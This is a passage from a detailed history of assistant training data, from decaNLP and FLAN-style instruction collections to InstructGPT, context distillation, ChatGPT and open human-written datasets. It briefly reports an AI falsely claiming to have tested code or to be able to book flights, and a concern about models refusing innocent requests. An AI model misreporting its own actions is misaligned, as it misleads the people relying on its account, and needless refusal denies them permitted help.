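Here $p_v$ covers a fixed vocabulary, $p_c$ copies words from the context and $p_q$ copies words from the question. The network computes the weights $\gamma$ and $\lambda$, both between 0 and 1, for each output word. It learned to copy from the passage for SQuAD, to use the vocabulary for translation into German, and to copy the label from the question for sentiment. Because it copied sentiment labels from the question, it could follow limited changes in the wording of a request. When McCann and colleagues replaced "positive" and "negative" in the question with "happy" and "angry", which had not appeared as labels in training, accuracy fell only slightly.

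Training on everything together had a cost. Each task below has its own measure, from 0 to 100.

| Task | Training examples | Separate networks | One joint network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading questions (SQuAD) | 87,599 | 75.5 | 74.3 |
| English–German translation | 196,884 | 25.5 | 13.7 |
| News summaries | 287,227 | 24.0 | 24.6 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 392,702 | 72.8 | 69.2 |
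| Sentiment | 6,920 | 88.1 | 86.4 |
| Who did what to whom | 6,414 | 75.2 | 77.6 |
| Extracting relations between things | 840,000 | 15.6 | 34.7 |
| Tracking a restaurant customer's wishes | 2,536 | 84.4 | 84.1 |
| Turning questions into database queries | 56,355 | 72.6 | 58.7 |
| What a pronoun refers to | 80 | 52.4 | 48.4 |

The joint network scored lower than the separate networks on seven of the ten tasks, but the gap was under five points except in translation and database queries, and it had only as many parameters as one of the separate networks. The score for relation extraction more than doubled. That dataset was already in the form of questions, as was the dataset for identifying who did what to whom, where the score also improved. The joint results come from a network trained on SQuAD alone before the other tasks were added. None of the other orderings that McCann and colleagues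 tried beat mixing all ten tasks from the start.

### Text in, text out

Google's T5 also uses one format for every task, but doesn't require tasks to be phrased as questions. In *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019) put a short prefix before each input. Given "translate English to German: That is good.", the model learns to output "Das ist gut." The model also writes class labels as words and numerical scores as digits, rounded to the nearest 0.2. This *text-to-text* format allows the same model and loss to be used for every task.

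The exact wording of the prefix had little effect. A prefix that always comes with the same task works as a name for that task, so T5 didn't need the ability to follow instructions. Raffel and colleagues also allowed separate fine-tuning for each task, which decaNLP ruled out. T5 added pretraining on a large amount of web text. The T5 paper's baseline model matched the reference answer exactly on 81% of SQuAD questions, against 50% for the same design without pretraining.

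*UnifiedQA* (Khashabi, Min and colleagues, 2020) started from T5 with 11 billion parameters and trained it on eight question-answering datasets. These covered four formats, in which the model had to copy a phrase, write one, choose an option, or say yes or no. The input had no prefixes, only the question, then any answer options, then any passage, on separate lines, so the model had to work out the format from the text. The paper then tested the model on twelve other datasets.

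| Training data | Average on all 12 unseen datasets | On the 9 without yes/no answers |
|---|---|---|
| All four formats | 60.7 | 56.4 |
| Written answers only | 45.8 | 50.5 |
| Multiple choice only | 42.3 | 54.4 |
| Extracted phrases only | 38.1 | 46.3 |
| Yes/no only | 24.2 | 4.5 |

Averaged over all twelve test sets, a model trained on a mix of formats scores 15 points higher than one trained on the best single format. But three of the test sets require yes-or-no answers, and a model trained only on multiple-choice questions scores between 3 and 10 on those. On the other nine, its average is only two points below the mixed model's. Most of the 15-point gain therefore comes from giving the right kind of answer, and a smaller part comes from finding the correct one.

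Khashabi and colleagues also retrained the model with one dataset left out at a time. Without the yes/no dataset BoolQ, its BoolQ score fell from 90.2 to 8.3. Without SQuAD 2.0, the only one of the eight datasets with unanswerable questions, its SQuAD 2.0 score fell from 89.6 to 47.3, while its score on the original SQuAD rose slightly. The model could still answer questions about a passage, but it had not learned to decline those the passage didn't answer.

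### What was missing

A model trained on these corpora could learn only the kinds of response they contained, and most contained very short answers. In all but one of the datasets that Khashabi and colleagues used, the average answer is under seven tokens. ELI5 is the main exception, but the documents supplied with its long answers often did not support them.

The only refusal in the datasets is "no answer", which means that the passage lacks the information. It is never a response to a harmful request or to a question that nobody can answer.

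These corpora had even less on how to handle an unclear question. The natural response is to ask what the person means, but QuAC's teachers could only select text and set a few signals, and *Conversational Machine Comprehension* notes that the dataset lacks clarification dialogues. Natural Questions contains ambiguous queries and queries with false assumptions, but the annotators marked them as bad without answering them, so there is no reply to learn from.

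Question-answering corpora didn't cover requests for a poem, an email or a plan. Bajaj and colleagues used a classifier to remove queries that weren't looking for a specific answer, and the filters for Natural Questions dropped most queries beginning with "how to". Even in decaNLP's dialogue task, the model only updates a record of what the customer wants and doesn't write a reply.

### Where they are now

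Reading tests are still in the training data of recent models, mainly through FLAN, a collection of older benchmarks reworded as instructions. Ai2's open model Olmo 3 was trained on 100 billion tokens of selected text in *midtraining*, a stage between pretraining and post-training. *Olmo 3* (2025) lists 5 billion of those tokens as FLAN, reused from the mixture for the previous model, OLMo 2. In post-training, FLAN supplies 89,981 of about 2.1 million demonstrations (4%) and 16,120 of about 150,000 comparisons (11%), according to the breakdown reproduced in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026). These shares are upper limits for question answering, because FLAN covers other tasks too. Ai2 had also removed all items that came from its evaluation benchmarks, including the benchmarks' training questions, according to *OLMo-Detect* (2026).

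Other projects use the original datasets. *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (2025) used 10,444 ELI5 questions for reinforcement learning on long answers. Researchers still use SQuAD and Natural Questions to train search models that find passages for a question, as in *Improving Dense Passage Retrieval with Multiple Positive Passages* (2025).

Some training data keeps only the format of question-answering corpora. A quarter of the 200,000 conversations used for fine-tuning in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) are multiple-choice science questions from Nvidia's Nemotron data. A related web collection, Nemotron-CC-HQ, includes pages that a model has rephrased as questions and answers. SQuAD's workers did roughly the same job for $9 an hour.

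It isn't clear that rephrasing pages as questions and answers helps. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) compared 10 billion tokens of the original pages with 10 billion tokens of the question-and-answer versions in midtraining. The average score on six benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 44.0% with the originals and to 44.1% with the rephrased text. The developers chose the originals, which did slightly better on general knowledge and mathematics.

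## Benchmarks rewritten as instructions

DecaNLP and UnifiedQA each put their tasks into one fixed layout, but people don't phrase their requests to a computer that way. In 2021, several research groups began rewriting old benchmarks as instructions in ordinary language, often with many wordings for the same task. They then fine-tuned models on large mixtures of these tasks, a method that became known as *instruction tuning*. They hoped a model trained this way could do a task it had not been trained on, from a description alone.

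Researchers had already published hundreds of labelled benchmarks, which are collections of inputs, such as film reviews, with the answers that people recorded for them. Turning these examples into instructions only required new wording around them.

### From a labelled item to an instruction

The first step is to choose the datasets. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) used 62 public datasets to train a Google model called FLAN, and sorted them into 12 clusters by type of task. In one cluster, *entailment*, each item has a premise, a hypothesis and a label for whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it or does neither. In one item, the premise is a conversation about riding an exercise bike that ends "I can't say that I really enjoy it." The hypothesis is "she really enjoys it", and the label is "no".

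The next step is to write templates, which are sentences with slots for the parts of an item. A program fills the slots for every item in the dataset. The table shows the results for the exercise bike, with the premise cut to its last sentence. The first template comes from FLAN and the second from P3, a collection described below. The third is a made-up example of an *inverted* template, in which the original output becomes part of the input.

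| Template | What the model reads | What it learns to write |
|---|---|---|
| FLAN | The premise, and then: Based on the paragraph above can we conclude that "she really enjoys it"? A list of the three possible answers follows. | No |
| P3 | If "I can't say that I really enjoy it" is true, is it also true that "she really enjoys it"? | No |
| Inverted | Write a statement that conflicts with this one: "I can't say that I really enjoy it." | She really enjoys it. |

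FLAN lists the possible answers in the prompt to solve a scoring problem. Earlier tests compared the probabilities a model gave to "yes" and "no" and took the more likely word as its answer. But a model may spread its probability over the many ways to say yes, leaving very little for the word "yes" itself. The list shows the model which words to use.

Wei and colleagues wrote ten templates for each dataset. Up to three of these inverted the task, such as by asking the model to write a film review. During training, the software picked a template at random for each example.

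The last step is to hold some tasks back for testing. If a model has trained on one entailment dataset and does well on another, it may have learned entailment and nothing about following instructions. Wei and colleagues therefore counted a dataset as unseen only if the model had trained on nothing from the same cluster. For the entailment tests, they also left paraphrase detection out of the training data, because two sentences that mean the same thing imply each other. Testing this way required a separate model for each cluster. For example, they could use the exercise-bike item to train the model they tested on translation, but not the one they tested on entailment.

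### Keeping large datasets from taking over

Benchmarks differ enormously in size. If the software draws training examples at random from everything, a few very large datasets will supply most of them. FLAN's builders borrowed a rule from T5 that limits how much any dataset can count. With $n_i$ for the number of examples in dataset $i$ and $K$ for the limit, the share of training examples from that dataset is

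$$r_i = \frac{\min(n_i, K)}{\sum_j \min(n_j, K)}$$

For three datasets, the shares are:

| Size of dataset | No limit | K = 30,000 | K = 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 90% | 46% | 33% |
| 50,000 | 9% | 46% | 33% |
| 5,000 | 1% | 8% | 33% |

Wei and colleagues used at most 30,000 examples from each dataset and set $K$ to 3,000, so every dataset with more than 3,000 examples had the same weight.

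This leaves most of the large datasets unused, but the loss seems small. In *Super-NaturalInstructions*, Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2022) varied the number of examples per task and found that performance on unseen tasks stopped improving at 64 examples per task. Adding more tasks continued to help, even with 757 in training.

### Seven collections in two years

The earliest of these collections, Natural Instructions, took its wording from the instructions that dataset builders had given to their crowdworkers. Mishra, Khashabi and colleagues (2021), in *Cross-Task Generalization via Natural Language Crowdsourcing Instructions*, obtained these instructions from the builders of nine datasets, mostly for question answering. The crowdworkers had usually worked in several steps, and Mishra and colleagues turned each step into a separate task. The QASC dataset gave them six tasks: producing a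 topic word, writing a fact, combining facts, writing a question, answering it and writing a wrong answer. In total they had 61 tasks with 193,000 examples. Each task came with a definition, things to avoid, and samples of good and bad answers. BART, a small language model, did 19% better on unseen tasks when trained with these instructions than without them.

FLAN followed in September 2021, and the Public Pool of Prompts (P3) a month later. To build P3, Sanh, Webson and colleagues asked other researchers to contribute templates and encouraged them to be creative (*Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, 2021). Thirty-six people from 24 institutions took part, and the collection grew to 2,073 templates for 177 datasets. One template presents paraphrase detection as a request from an administrator of the website Quora who wants to know whether to merge two posts.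 Sanh and colleagues used part of P3 to train T0, a version of T5 with 11 billion parameters.

Super-NaturalInstructions is much larger, with 1,616 tasks of 76 types in 55 languages. It had 88 contributors, some students doing a class project. They took tasks from public datasets and from the intermediate steps of crowdsourcing, or invented simple ones, such as finding the longest palindrome in a string. A task definition averages 57 words, compared with 8 in FLAN, and usually comes with two or three good and bad examples.

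Later collections mostly combined and extended these. Muennighoff, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Crosslingual Generalization through Multitask Finetuning*, built xP3, which puts P3's kind of English prompt around data in many languages, and used it to train BLOOMZ and mT0. At Meta, Iyer, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *OPT-IML*, merged eight collections into 1,991 tasks. SQuAD was in almost all of these collections. One question about cause and effect appeared in at least four, and the correct output was "The bomb exploded." in three of them and the number 1 in the other. With so much repetition, a test question could easily have a near-copy in the training data, so Iyer and colleagues searched for shared sequences of 13 tokens and checked about 14,000 pairs of training and test tasks by hand.

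Google's Flan 2022 combines FLAN, P3 and Super-NaturalInstructions with extra tasks in dialogue, programming and step-by-step reasoning, 1,836 tasks in all. Longpre, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *The Flan Collection*, counted how many tasks from the other collections it contains:

| Collection | Release | Tasks | Also in Flan 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Instructions | April 2021 | 61 | 61 |
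| FLAN | September 2021 | 62 | 62 |
| P3, as used for T0 | October 2021 | 62 | 62 |
| Super-NaturalInstructions | April 2022 | 1,613 | 1,556 |
| xP3 | November 2022 | 71 | 53 |
| OPT-IML | December 2022 | 2,207 | About 2,067 |

The totals differ a little from those the builders reported because everyone defines a task differently, and the OPT-IML figure includes duplicates. Flan 2022 came out in October 2022, before xP3 and OPT-IML, so its overlap with them comes from shared sources, not from copying in either direction.

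### FLAN on tasks it had not practised

FLAN started from LaMDA's base model, which had 137 billion parameters and had not yet been trained on rated conversations. The base model followed instructions very poorly. When Wei and colleagues asked it to translate "The dog runs." into French, it wrote that the dog runs after the cat. To make the comparison fairer, they tested the base model with prompts written for GPT-3, which set up each task as a text to complete. None of the models in this table were given solved examples in their prompts. FLAN's figures are averages over several templates. Translation scores measure overlap with a human translation, and the others are percentages of correct answers.

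| Test | Base model | FLAN | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment (ANLI, round 2; guessing gives 33) | 39.9 | 43.9 | 35.4 |
| Entailment (RTE; guessing gives 50) | 73.3 | 78.3 | 63.5 |
| Science questions (OpenBookQA; guessing gives 25) | 41.8 | 77.4 | 57.6 |
| English to French | 11.2 | 32.9 | 25.2 |
| German to English | 20.8 | 38.9 | 27.2 |
| Sentence endings that depend on who is meant (Winogrande; guessing gives 50) | 68.3 | 67.3 | 70.2 |

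FLAN beat GPT-3, a larger model, on 20 of 25 datasets. That count uses whichever template did best on a separate set of labelled examples, so it slightly overstates FLAN's performance. Instruction tuning helped least on tests such as Winogrande that already look like ordinary text with the ending missing, because a base model is already good at completing sentences and an instruction to do so adds little. FLAN beat its own base model on only three of seven tests of common sense and pronoun resolution.

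To test whether the instructions mattered or only the training on many tasks, Wei and colleagues trained two more versions on the same datasets without instructions. One was given only inputs and outputs. The other was also given the dataset's name, much like T5's prefixes, though a name gives little information about an unfamiliar task. On four unseen task clusters, FLAN averaged 55.2, the version with names 46.6 and the version with only inputs and outputs 37.3.

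FLAN and T0 appeared within weeks of each other but led to different conclusions about whether more templates help. For FLAN, Wei and colleagues found that ten templates per dataset were hardly better than one, whereas using four datasets per cluster instead of one improved scores by almost 10%. For T0, Sanh and colleagues found that going from one template per dataset to an average of 5.7 raised the median score on 8 of 11 unseen datasets, and that adding the inverted templates raised it on 9 of 11. They suggested that P3's templates help more because they vary more, which seems plausible given the Quora administrator template, but they didn't test this directly.

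The other disagreement is about model size. In Wei and colleagues' experiments, instruction tuning made models of 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at unseen tasks. They guessed that the training tasks had used up the small models' capacity. But Sanh and colleagues got clear gains with a 3-billion-parameter model, and Longpre and colleagues later found that T5 models of nearly every size kept improving on unseen tests as the number of training tasks grew to the full set of about 1,800. Capacity therefore can't be the whole explanation. Sanh and colleagues point instead to T5's design and pretraining, in which the model learns to fill in missing text before it learns to continue text.

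### Flan 2022 with parts taken out

Longpre and colleagues used a single base model, T5 with 3 billion parameters, to compare collections that earlier projects had tried on very different models. Their main unseen test was MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects. Without solved examples in the prompt, the scores were:

| Training collection | MMLU |
|---|---|
| Flan 2022 | 50.3 |
| P3 | 46.1 |
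| FLAN 2021 | 41.4 |
| Super-NaturalInstructions | 35.6 |

OPT-IML's largest model, with 175 billion parameters, scored 49.1. Its lower score may not be due to the collection, because it also had a different base model. The two collections contain nearly the same tasks, and Longpre and colleagues suspect that differences in formatting mattered more. Flan 2022 varies the position of the instruction, the separators between examples and whether a question lists its answer options.

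They then removed four ingredients of Flan 2022, one at a time. The first is data with *chain-of-thought* answers, which write out the reasoning before the result. The second is inverted tasks, in which the model is given, for example, a piece of code and has to write the programming question that it answers. The older collections already contained such tasks, so Longpre and colleagues inverted only the others, adding three inverted examples for every ten ordinary ones. The third is the balance between sources, and the fourth is *few-shot* templates, which put several solved examples before the real question. Prompts without solved examples are *zero-shot*. The "practised tasks" are eight tests whose training examples were in the mixture, and the reasoning tests ask for step-by-step answers.

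| Version | Practised tasks, zero-shot | MMLU, zero-shot | MMLU, few-shot | Reasoning, zero-shot | Reasoning, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 73.8 | 50.3 | 52.4 | 35.8 | 34.1 |
| No chain-of-thought data | 73.3 | 47.5 | 46.9 | 28.8 | 24.6 |
| No inversion | 73.8 | 41.7 | 41.2 | 32.2 | 23.5 |
| No balancing | 71.2 | 45.4 | 45.8 | 32.3 | 30.5 |
| No few-shot templates | 72.5 | 47.3 | 38.7 | 38.9 | 28.6 |

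Removing inversion lowered MMLU scores by 9 points zero-shot and 11 points few-shot, more than removing the reasoning data did, but made no difference on tasks seen in training. This is surprising, because writing a question for a given answer doesn't seem much like answering exam questions. Inverted tasks force the model to read the instruction, since the same dataset now requires different outputs depending on the wording. That might explain the result, but these experiments can't confirm it. Iyer and colleagues had instead deleted the templates in FLAN and P3 that changed the original task, to keep their task categories clean.

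Including few-shot templates in training raised the model's score by 14 points on few-shot MMLU and 3 points on zero-shot MMLU. Longpre and colleagues had expected a trade-off between the two kinds of prompt, but found that making as little as 5% of the templates few-shot greatly improved zero-shot results, and that any share from 10% to 90% worked about equally well. On the zero-shot reasoning tests, however, the model scored 3 points higher without few-shot templates.

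The figures for balancing deserve some caution, because Longpre and colleagues tuned the mixture partly on MMLU, which should raise its MMLU score. To choose the weights, they left out one source at a time, ranked the sources by the effect on MMLU, and then adjusted by judgement. MMLU is also less "unseen" than FLAN's test clusters were, because the training data included other multiple-choice exams, in school science.

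The same leave-one-out experiment shows that a source with many tasks can add little to the score. A model trained on an equal mixture of all sources scored 47.3 on MMLU. Without Super-NaturalInstructions, which supplies more than 1,500 of the 1,800 or so tasks, the score was still 46.8. Leaving out only FLAN 2021 lowered the score to 45.7, and leaving out only the part of P3 that FLAN doesn't cover lowered it to 44.7. In the final mixture, Super-NaturalInstructions has a weight of about 25%, P3 28%, and FLAN 2021 together with the new dialogue and programming tasks 46%.

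When the tasks are drawn at random from the whole collection, however, more are better. Longpre and colleagues trained models on anywhere from eight tasks to all of them, always including the eight practised ones. Each doubling of the number of tasks raised MMLU scores by about the same amount. Scores on the practised tasks peaked at around 200 tasks and then fell, although larger models peaked later and lost less. Someone who needs a model for a few known jobs would therefore want a smaller mixture than someone who doesn't know what users will ask. Even for a single task, further training of an instruction-tuned model took fewer steps and gave better results than the same training on plain T5.

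### Short answers to unusual requests

A template changes the question but normally keeps the benchmark's recorded answer, which is usually short. In nine of FLAN's twelve clusters, the model usually has to pick an option, give a label or produce a few words. Only translation, summarization and describing structured data regularly require whole sentences. The inverted templates add some longer outputs. Wang, Mishra and colleagues admit that Super-NaturalInstructions is also skewed towards short responses and towards English, and think this may reflect the tasks available in the field.

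Errors in the original datasets carry over too. To illustrate the translation data, Wei and colleagues print an English sentence about the town of Nordenham with a supposed German translation that is about a slope on a road in Loyermoor. If the mismatch was already in the dataset, every template applied to that example repeats it.

Models also learn the conventions of the collection they trained on. Wang, Mishra and colleagues tested several models on unseen tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions using ROUGE-L, which scores from 0 to 100 how closely an output matches the wording of the reference answer. T0 scored 32.3, barely above the 30.2 scored by the T5 model without instruction tuning. Tk-Instruct, a model of the same size that trained on other tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions, scored 62.0. Wang and colleagues suspect that T0 did badly because P3's prompts look different from the long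 task definitions in Super-NaturalInstructions.

They found the same effect within their own collection. A smaller model trained with two solved examples per task and no definitions scored 49.3 on prompts in that format, but only 22.4 on prompts with just a definition. Training with both made the model much less dependent on the format, with scores of 49.0 and 42.1 on the same two kinds of prompt. Some of what looks like skill at following instructions is therefore familiarity with one style of instruction, and mixing styles, as Flan 2022 does, partly fixes this.

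No mixture of these collections looks much like what people type to an assistant. Few users supply a paragraph and ask which of three listed conclusions it supports. FLAN also sometimes failed at requests people find easy. It failed to return the second word of a sentence, and when asked to answer a question in Danish, it translated the question into Danish. Longpre and colleagues expected creative writing and open-ended conversation to come from other kinds of data, such as model-written examples and human feedback on a model's replies. The builders of these collections could reword tasks freely, but they took the tasks themselves from existing datasets and the steps used to make those datasets, apart from some simple invented exercises.

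## Human-written answers to real requests

The instruction collections of 2021 and 2022 reused tasks that researchers had designed to test language software. For InstructGPT, OpenAI started from requests that customers had typed into its models, and paid people to write good replies. It later reused this data for ChatGPT. Companies and volunteers without access to the data built similar open datasets.

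### Prompts from contractors and customers

GPT-3's users sent it text to continue and rarely gave it instructions. Ouyang and colleagues give a made-up but realistic example, a list of baby names that stops after Alfred and Theo.

About 40 contractors hired by OpenAI through Upwork and Scale AI wrote the first prompts. They invented some freely. For others, they wrote an instruction, such as to label tweets as positive or negative, along with several solved examples. They based the rest on how people applying for access to OpenAI's models had said they planned to use them. Another contractor first rewrote those plans in vaguer terms to protect the applicants.

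In early 2021, OpenAI gave customers a model trained on this material and collected the prompts they typed into the Playground, a web page for trying out its models. OpenAI notified users that it might train on their prompts each time they switched to an InstructGPT model. It left out requests from products that customers had built on its models, because informed consent was harder to get there.

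To keep the requests varied, OpenAI removed prompts that shared a long opening with another prompt, and kept at most 200 per user. It also divided the data by user, so the test prompts came from customers who had contributed nothing to training. The training prompts had three purposes:

| Purpose | Written by contractors | Written by customers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations, for supervised fine-tuning | 11,295 | 1,430 | 12,725 |
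| Rankings of answers, for the reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | 33,207 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 | 31,144 |

Customers wrote only 11% of the prompts in the demonstration set. The contractors' prompts covered fewer different tasks than their total suggests, because OpenAI could turn one instruction with ten solved examples into ten training records, each using a different example as the question and the other nine as context. Most of the real requests entered training later, through the rankings and reinforcement learning.

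Contractors sorted the ranking prompts by type of task. The examples below paraphrase Ouyang and colleagues' illustrations.

| Type of task | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | 45.6% | Write a story about a bear who befriends a seal |
| Open question answering | 12.4% | Who built the Statue of Liberty? |
| Brainstorming | 11.2% | Suggest ways to feel enthusiastic about a career again |
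| Chat | 8.4% | Play Marv, a chatbot that answers reluctantly and sarcastically |
| Rewriting | 6.6% | Make a very formal text more light-hearted |
| Summarization | 4.2% | Summarize a text for a seven-year-old |
| Classification | 3.5% | Rate how sarcastic somebody is from 1 to 10 |
| Other | 3.5% | A fragment with no clear task |
| Closed question answering | 2.6% | Give the moral of the story supplied |
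| Extraction | 1.9% | List the place names in an article |

An open question asks for general knowledge, while a closed one comes with the text that should contain the answer. Closed questions made up 2.6% of these requests, while SQuAD and CoQA consist entirely of them.

The customers were not representative of the public, because for most of the project OpenAI admitted them from a waiting list that began with its own employees. About 96% of the data was in English.

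### What the contractors wrote

OpenAI chose the contractors by testing whether they flagged sensitive text and ranked answers as its researchers did, and how well they answered sensitive prompts. Of the 19 who later filled in a survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American.

For each prompt, a contractor had to work out what the user wanted and write a good response, or skip the prompt if the task was very unclear. While producing training data, the contractors put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness, but OpenAI put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. It had decided not to train the model to refuse harmful requests yet, partly because the model might also refuse innocent ones. When told to be as biased as possible, InstructGPT wrote more toxic text than GPT-3.

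The demonstrations were short. Answers to the contractors' own prompts averaged 38 tokens, and half had 18 or fewer, while answers to customers' prompts averaged 88. Many of the contractors' prompts gave several solved examples and then called for a label or a brief reply, so this part of the data was closer to FLAN than one would expect from the table of customers' requests.

OpenAI trained on the demonstrations 16 times. After the first pass, the model got worse at predicting the wording of demonstrations it had not seen, but human ratings of its replies kept improving. As in conversation, a request has many good answers, and a model can write one without assigning a high probability to the contractor's answer.

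### The test against FLAN and T0

Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned the largest GPT-3 model on FLAN and on an extended version of T0's training data, using about a million examples of each. They compared the resulting models with the same GPT-3 model fine-tuned only on the demonstrations, which they called the SFT baseline. Contractors judged the models' answers to prompts from customers whose data was not used in training.

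| Model | How often judges preferred it to the SFT baseline |
|---|---|
| InstructGPT (demonstrations, then RLHF) | 73.4% |
| GPT-3 trained on FLAN | 29.8% |
| GPT-3 trained on T0's data | 26.8% |

The test favoured InstructGPT in several ways. The prompts came from the same web page as its training prompts, and the judges were from the team that had written its demonstrations and ranked its answers. InstructGPT had also been trained with RLHF, while the FLAN and T0 models had not.

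The SFT baseline beat FLAN and T0 roughly seven times out of ten, although it was trained on fewer than 13,000 demonstrations and they were trained on about a million reworded benchmark items. None of the three had RLHF, so that can't explain the result. Ouyang and colleagues call FLAN and T0 "slightly worse" than the baseline, which seems too mild. They blame the choice of tasks: classification and question answering made up about 18% of customers' requests, while generation and brainstorming made up 57%. But many of the short demonstrations were also for tasks that needed little text, which complicates this explanation. The contractors' familiarity with the style they had been taught to write may explain some of the gap. Judges who had produced no training data also preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3, which suggests that its advantage over the base model did not just reflect the original team's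 taste.

The comparison with GPT-3 looks quite different on reading tests. The table gives $F_1$ (word-overlap) scores on SQuAD 2.0 and on DROP, a test that requires some arithmetic.

| Test | GPT-3 | SFT baseline | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0, no solved examples in the prompt | 64.3 | 57.7 | 59.9 |
| SQuAD 2.0, with solved examples | 69.8 | 65.9 | 69.9 |
| DROP, no solved examples | 27.5 | 15.8 | 15.2 |
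| DROP, with solved examples | 35.3 | 35.9 | 33.3 |

After training on the demonstrations, the DROP score fell by more than 11 points when the model had no solved examples, but it didn't fall when solved examples showed what an answer should look like. Much of the apparent loss of ability was therefore probably a change in the form of the answers, which lowers a score based on shared words. Ouyang and colleagues thought the most widely useful model would combine both kinds of data.

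### Anthropic's fourteen invented conversations

OpenAI's criteria for a good answer came from Anthropic, a rival company founded by former OpenAI researchers. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) proposed that an assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless, and that it should handle any text task through conversation. Such an assistant would combine the multi-turn dialogue of earlier chatbots with the range of tasks in the instruction collections.

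Their first assistant needed no fine-tuning. Two of the researchers wrote 14 fictional conversations, totalling about 4,600 words, between a human and a polite, helpful and accurate assistant. They placed these before the user's message, and the base model replied in the same manner. None of the conversations showed the assistant refusing a dangerous request, yet the models often avoided harmful behaviour. The pretraining data presumably contained enough about polite, careful people for the model to infer the rest of the assistant's character.

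A long prompt takes up context space and computation every time the model replies. But training on the 14 conversations in the usual way would not have the same effect as putting them in the prompt. Askell and colleagues give the example of a list of the numbers from 1 to 63. A model with this list in its prompt predicts 64 next, whereas a model fine-tuned on the list learns that texts tend to look like it and still doesn't predict that a new text will open with 64.

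They therefore trained a model to behave without the prompt as the original behaved with it, a method they called *context distillation*. The loss is

$$L(\theta) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_0(X \mid C)\,\|\,p_\theta(X)\big)$$

where $C$ is the prompt, $X$ is some other text, $p_0$ is the original model and $p_\theta$ is the model in training. The symbol $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ stands for the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. For a single position in the text it is

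$$\sum_v p_0(v \mid C, x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1}) \log \frac{p_0(v \mid C, x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})}{p_\theta(v \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})}$$

with the sum running over every token $v$ that could come next.

Askell and colleagues put the 14 invented conversations before samples of other text. Half of the samples were ordinary pretraining data, and the other half were questions from the Stack Exchange forums, with each answer labelled as the assistant's. They ran their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, over the combined text and stored the probabilities of its 50 most likely tokens at each position, with one further category for all other tokens. They then removed the conversations and trained models of every size to match the stored probabilities, so the conversations affected training only through the largest model's predictions.

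When contractors compared replies, the distilled 52-billion-parameter model won 46% of the time against the same model with the full prompt, so distillation preserved most of the effect. With a prompt of just one conversation, the model won 47% of the time. Neither figure measures how much the prompt improved on no prompt, a comparison Askell and colleagues didn't run because an unprompted model would rarely have kept to the dialogue format.

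They also doubted that imitation could make an assistant honest about itself, since a model might copy the manner of an honest person while falsely implying that it could book a flight. Their own format for testing programming has this problem, because it begins the assistant's reply with a false claim to have tried out the code.

### ChatGPT's trainers play both sides

InstructGPT mostly answered single requests. For ChatGPT, OpenAI (2022) had human trainers write whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant. The trainers could see a model's suggestions while writing the assistant's replies, much as one speaker in Blended Skill Talk could, so the conversations probably include some model-written phrases that the trainers accepted. OpenAI then converted the InstructGPT data into dialogues and mixed it with the new ones.

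OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the number of dialogues or the share of text that came from suggestions. It compares the two models on a question about Christopher Columbus arriving in the US in 2015. InstructGPT answered that he had been very excited to be there. ChatGPT pointed out that he died in 1506, then imagined his reaction to the modern country. Ouyang and colleagues had suspected that InstructGPT accepted false assumptions because few of its training prompts contained any. The new dialogues may have helped, but ChatGPT also had a newer base model, so the example doesn't show which change caused the improvement.

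The announcement also explains a problem with learning from human answers. The best reply depends on what the model has already learned, but a demonstration reflects what its writer knows. Suppose a trainer correctly writes that a village library opened in 1963. If the model didn't learn this date in pretraining, imitating the answer trains it to give a date when it has no basis for one. If the trainer instead writes "I don't know" in reply to a question the model could have answered correctly, imitation trains the model not to answer.

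OpenAI attributed ChatGPT's long-windedness partly to trainers who preferred longer answers that looked more thorough. ChatGPT also usually guessed what an ambiguous question meant instead of asking, even though OpenAI's instructions for evaluating InstructGPT had listed asking for clarification as helpful behaviour. Including a behaviour in the guidelines therefore doesn't ensure that the model learns it.

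### Open datasets of human answers

OpenAI didn't publish its demonstrations, so other groups had to make their own. Databricks, a data software company, had trained a chatbot called Dolly on Alpaca, the dataset of answers from an OpenAI model. SiliconANGLE (2023) reports that customers immediately asked whether they could use Dolly commercially. They could not, because OpenAI's terms prohibited using its models' output to build a competitor.

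Databricks collected training data by holding a contest among its staff. It asked 5,000 employees for questions and answers, summaries, creative prose and anything else a model might usefully learn, according to Tech Brew's *Why Databricks tapped its entire workforce to write training data* (2023). Databricks told them to avoid generative AI and to use no websites except Wikipedia. They wrote more than 15,000 records in eight categories, seven of which came from the InstructGPT paper. The dataset therefore reflects OpenAI's view of what people ask for but contains none of OpenAI's text. Databricks released it under a licence that allows commercial use.

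Hugging Face's No Robots, from late 2023, follows InstructGPT even more closely. Paid annotators wrote its 10,000 prompts and answers, including 4,560 generation tasks, 1,240 open questions and 260 closed ones. These percentages match those in OpenAI's table, so the requests customers made to an early model in 2021 also set the mix of tasks for a dataset made two years later.

More than 13,500 volunteers contributed to *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023). The data is stored as trees, like Reddit threads, but people wrote every branch for training. A volunteer did one small job at a time: writing an opening prompt, replying as the user or the assistant, rating a message, or ranking several assistant replies to the same message. If someone left, another volunteer could continue the conversation. So many people wanted to write opening prompts that the website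 chose among them by lottery.

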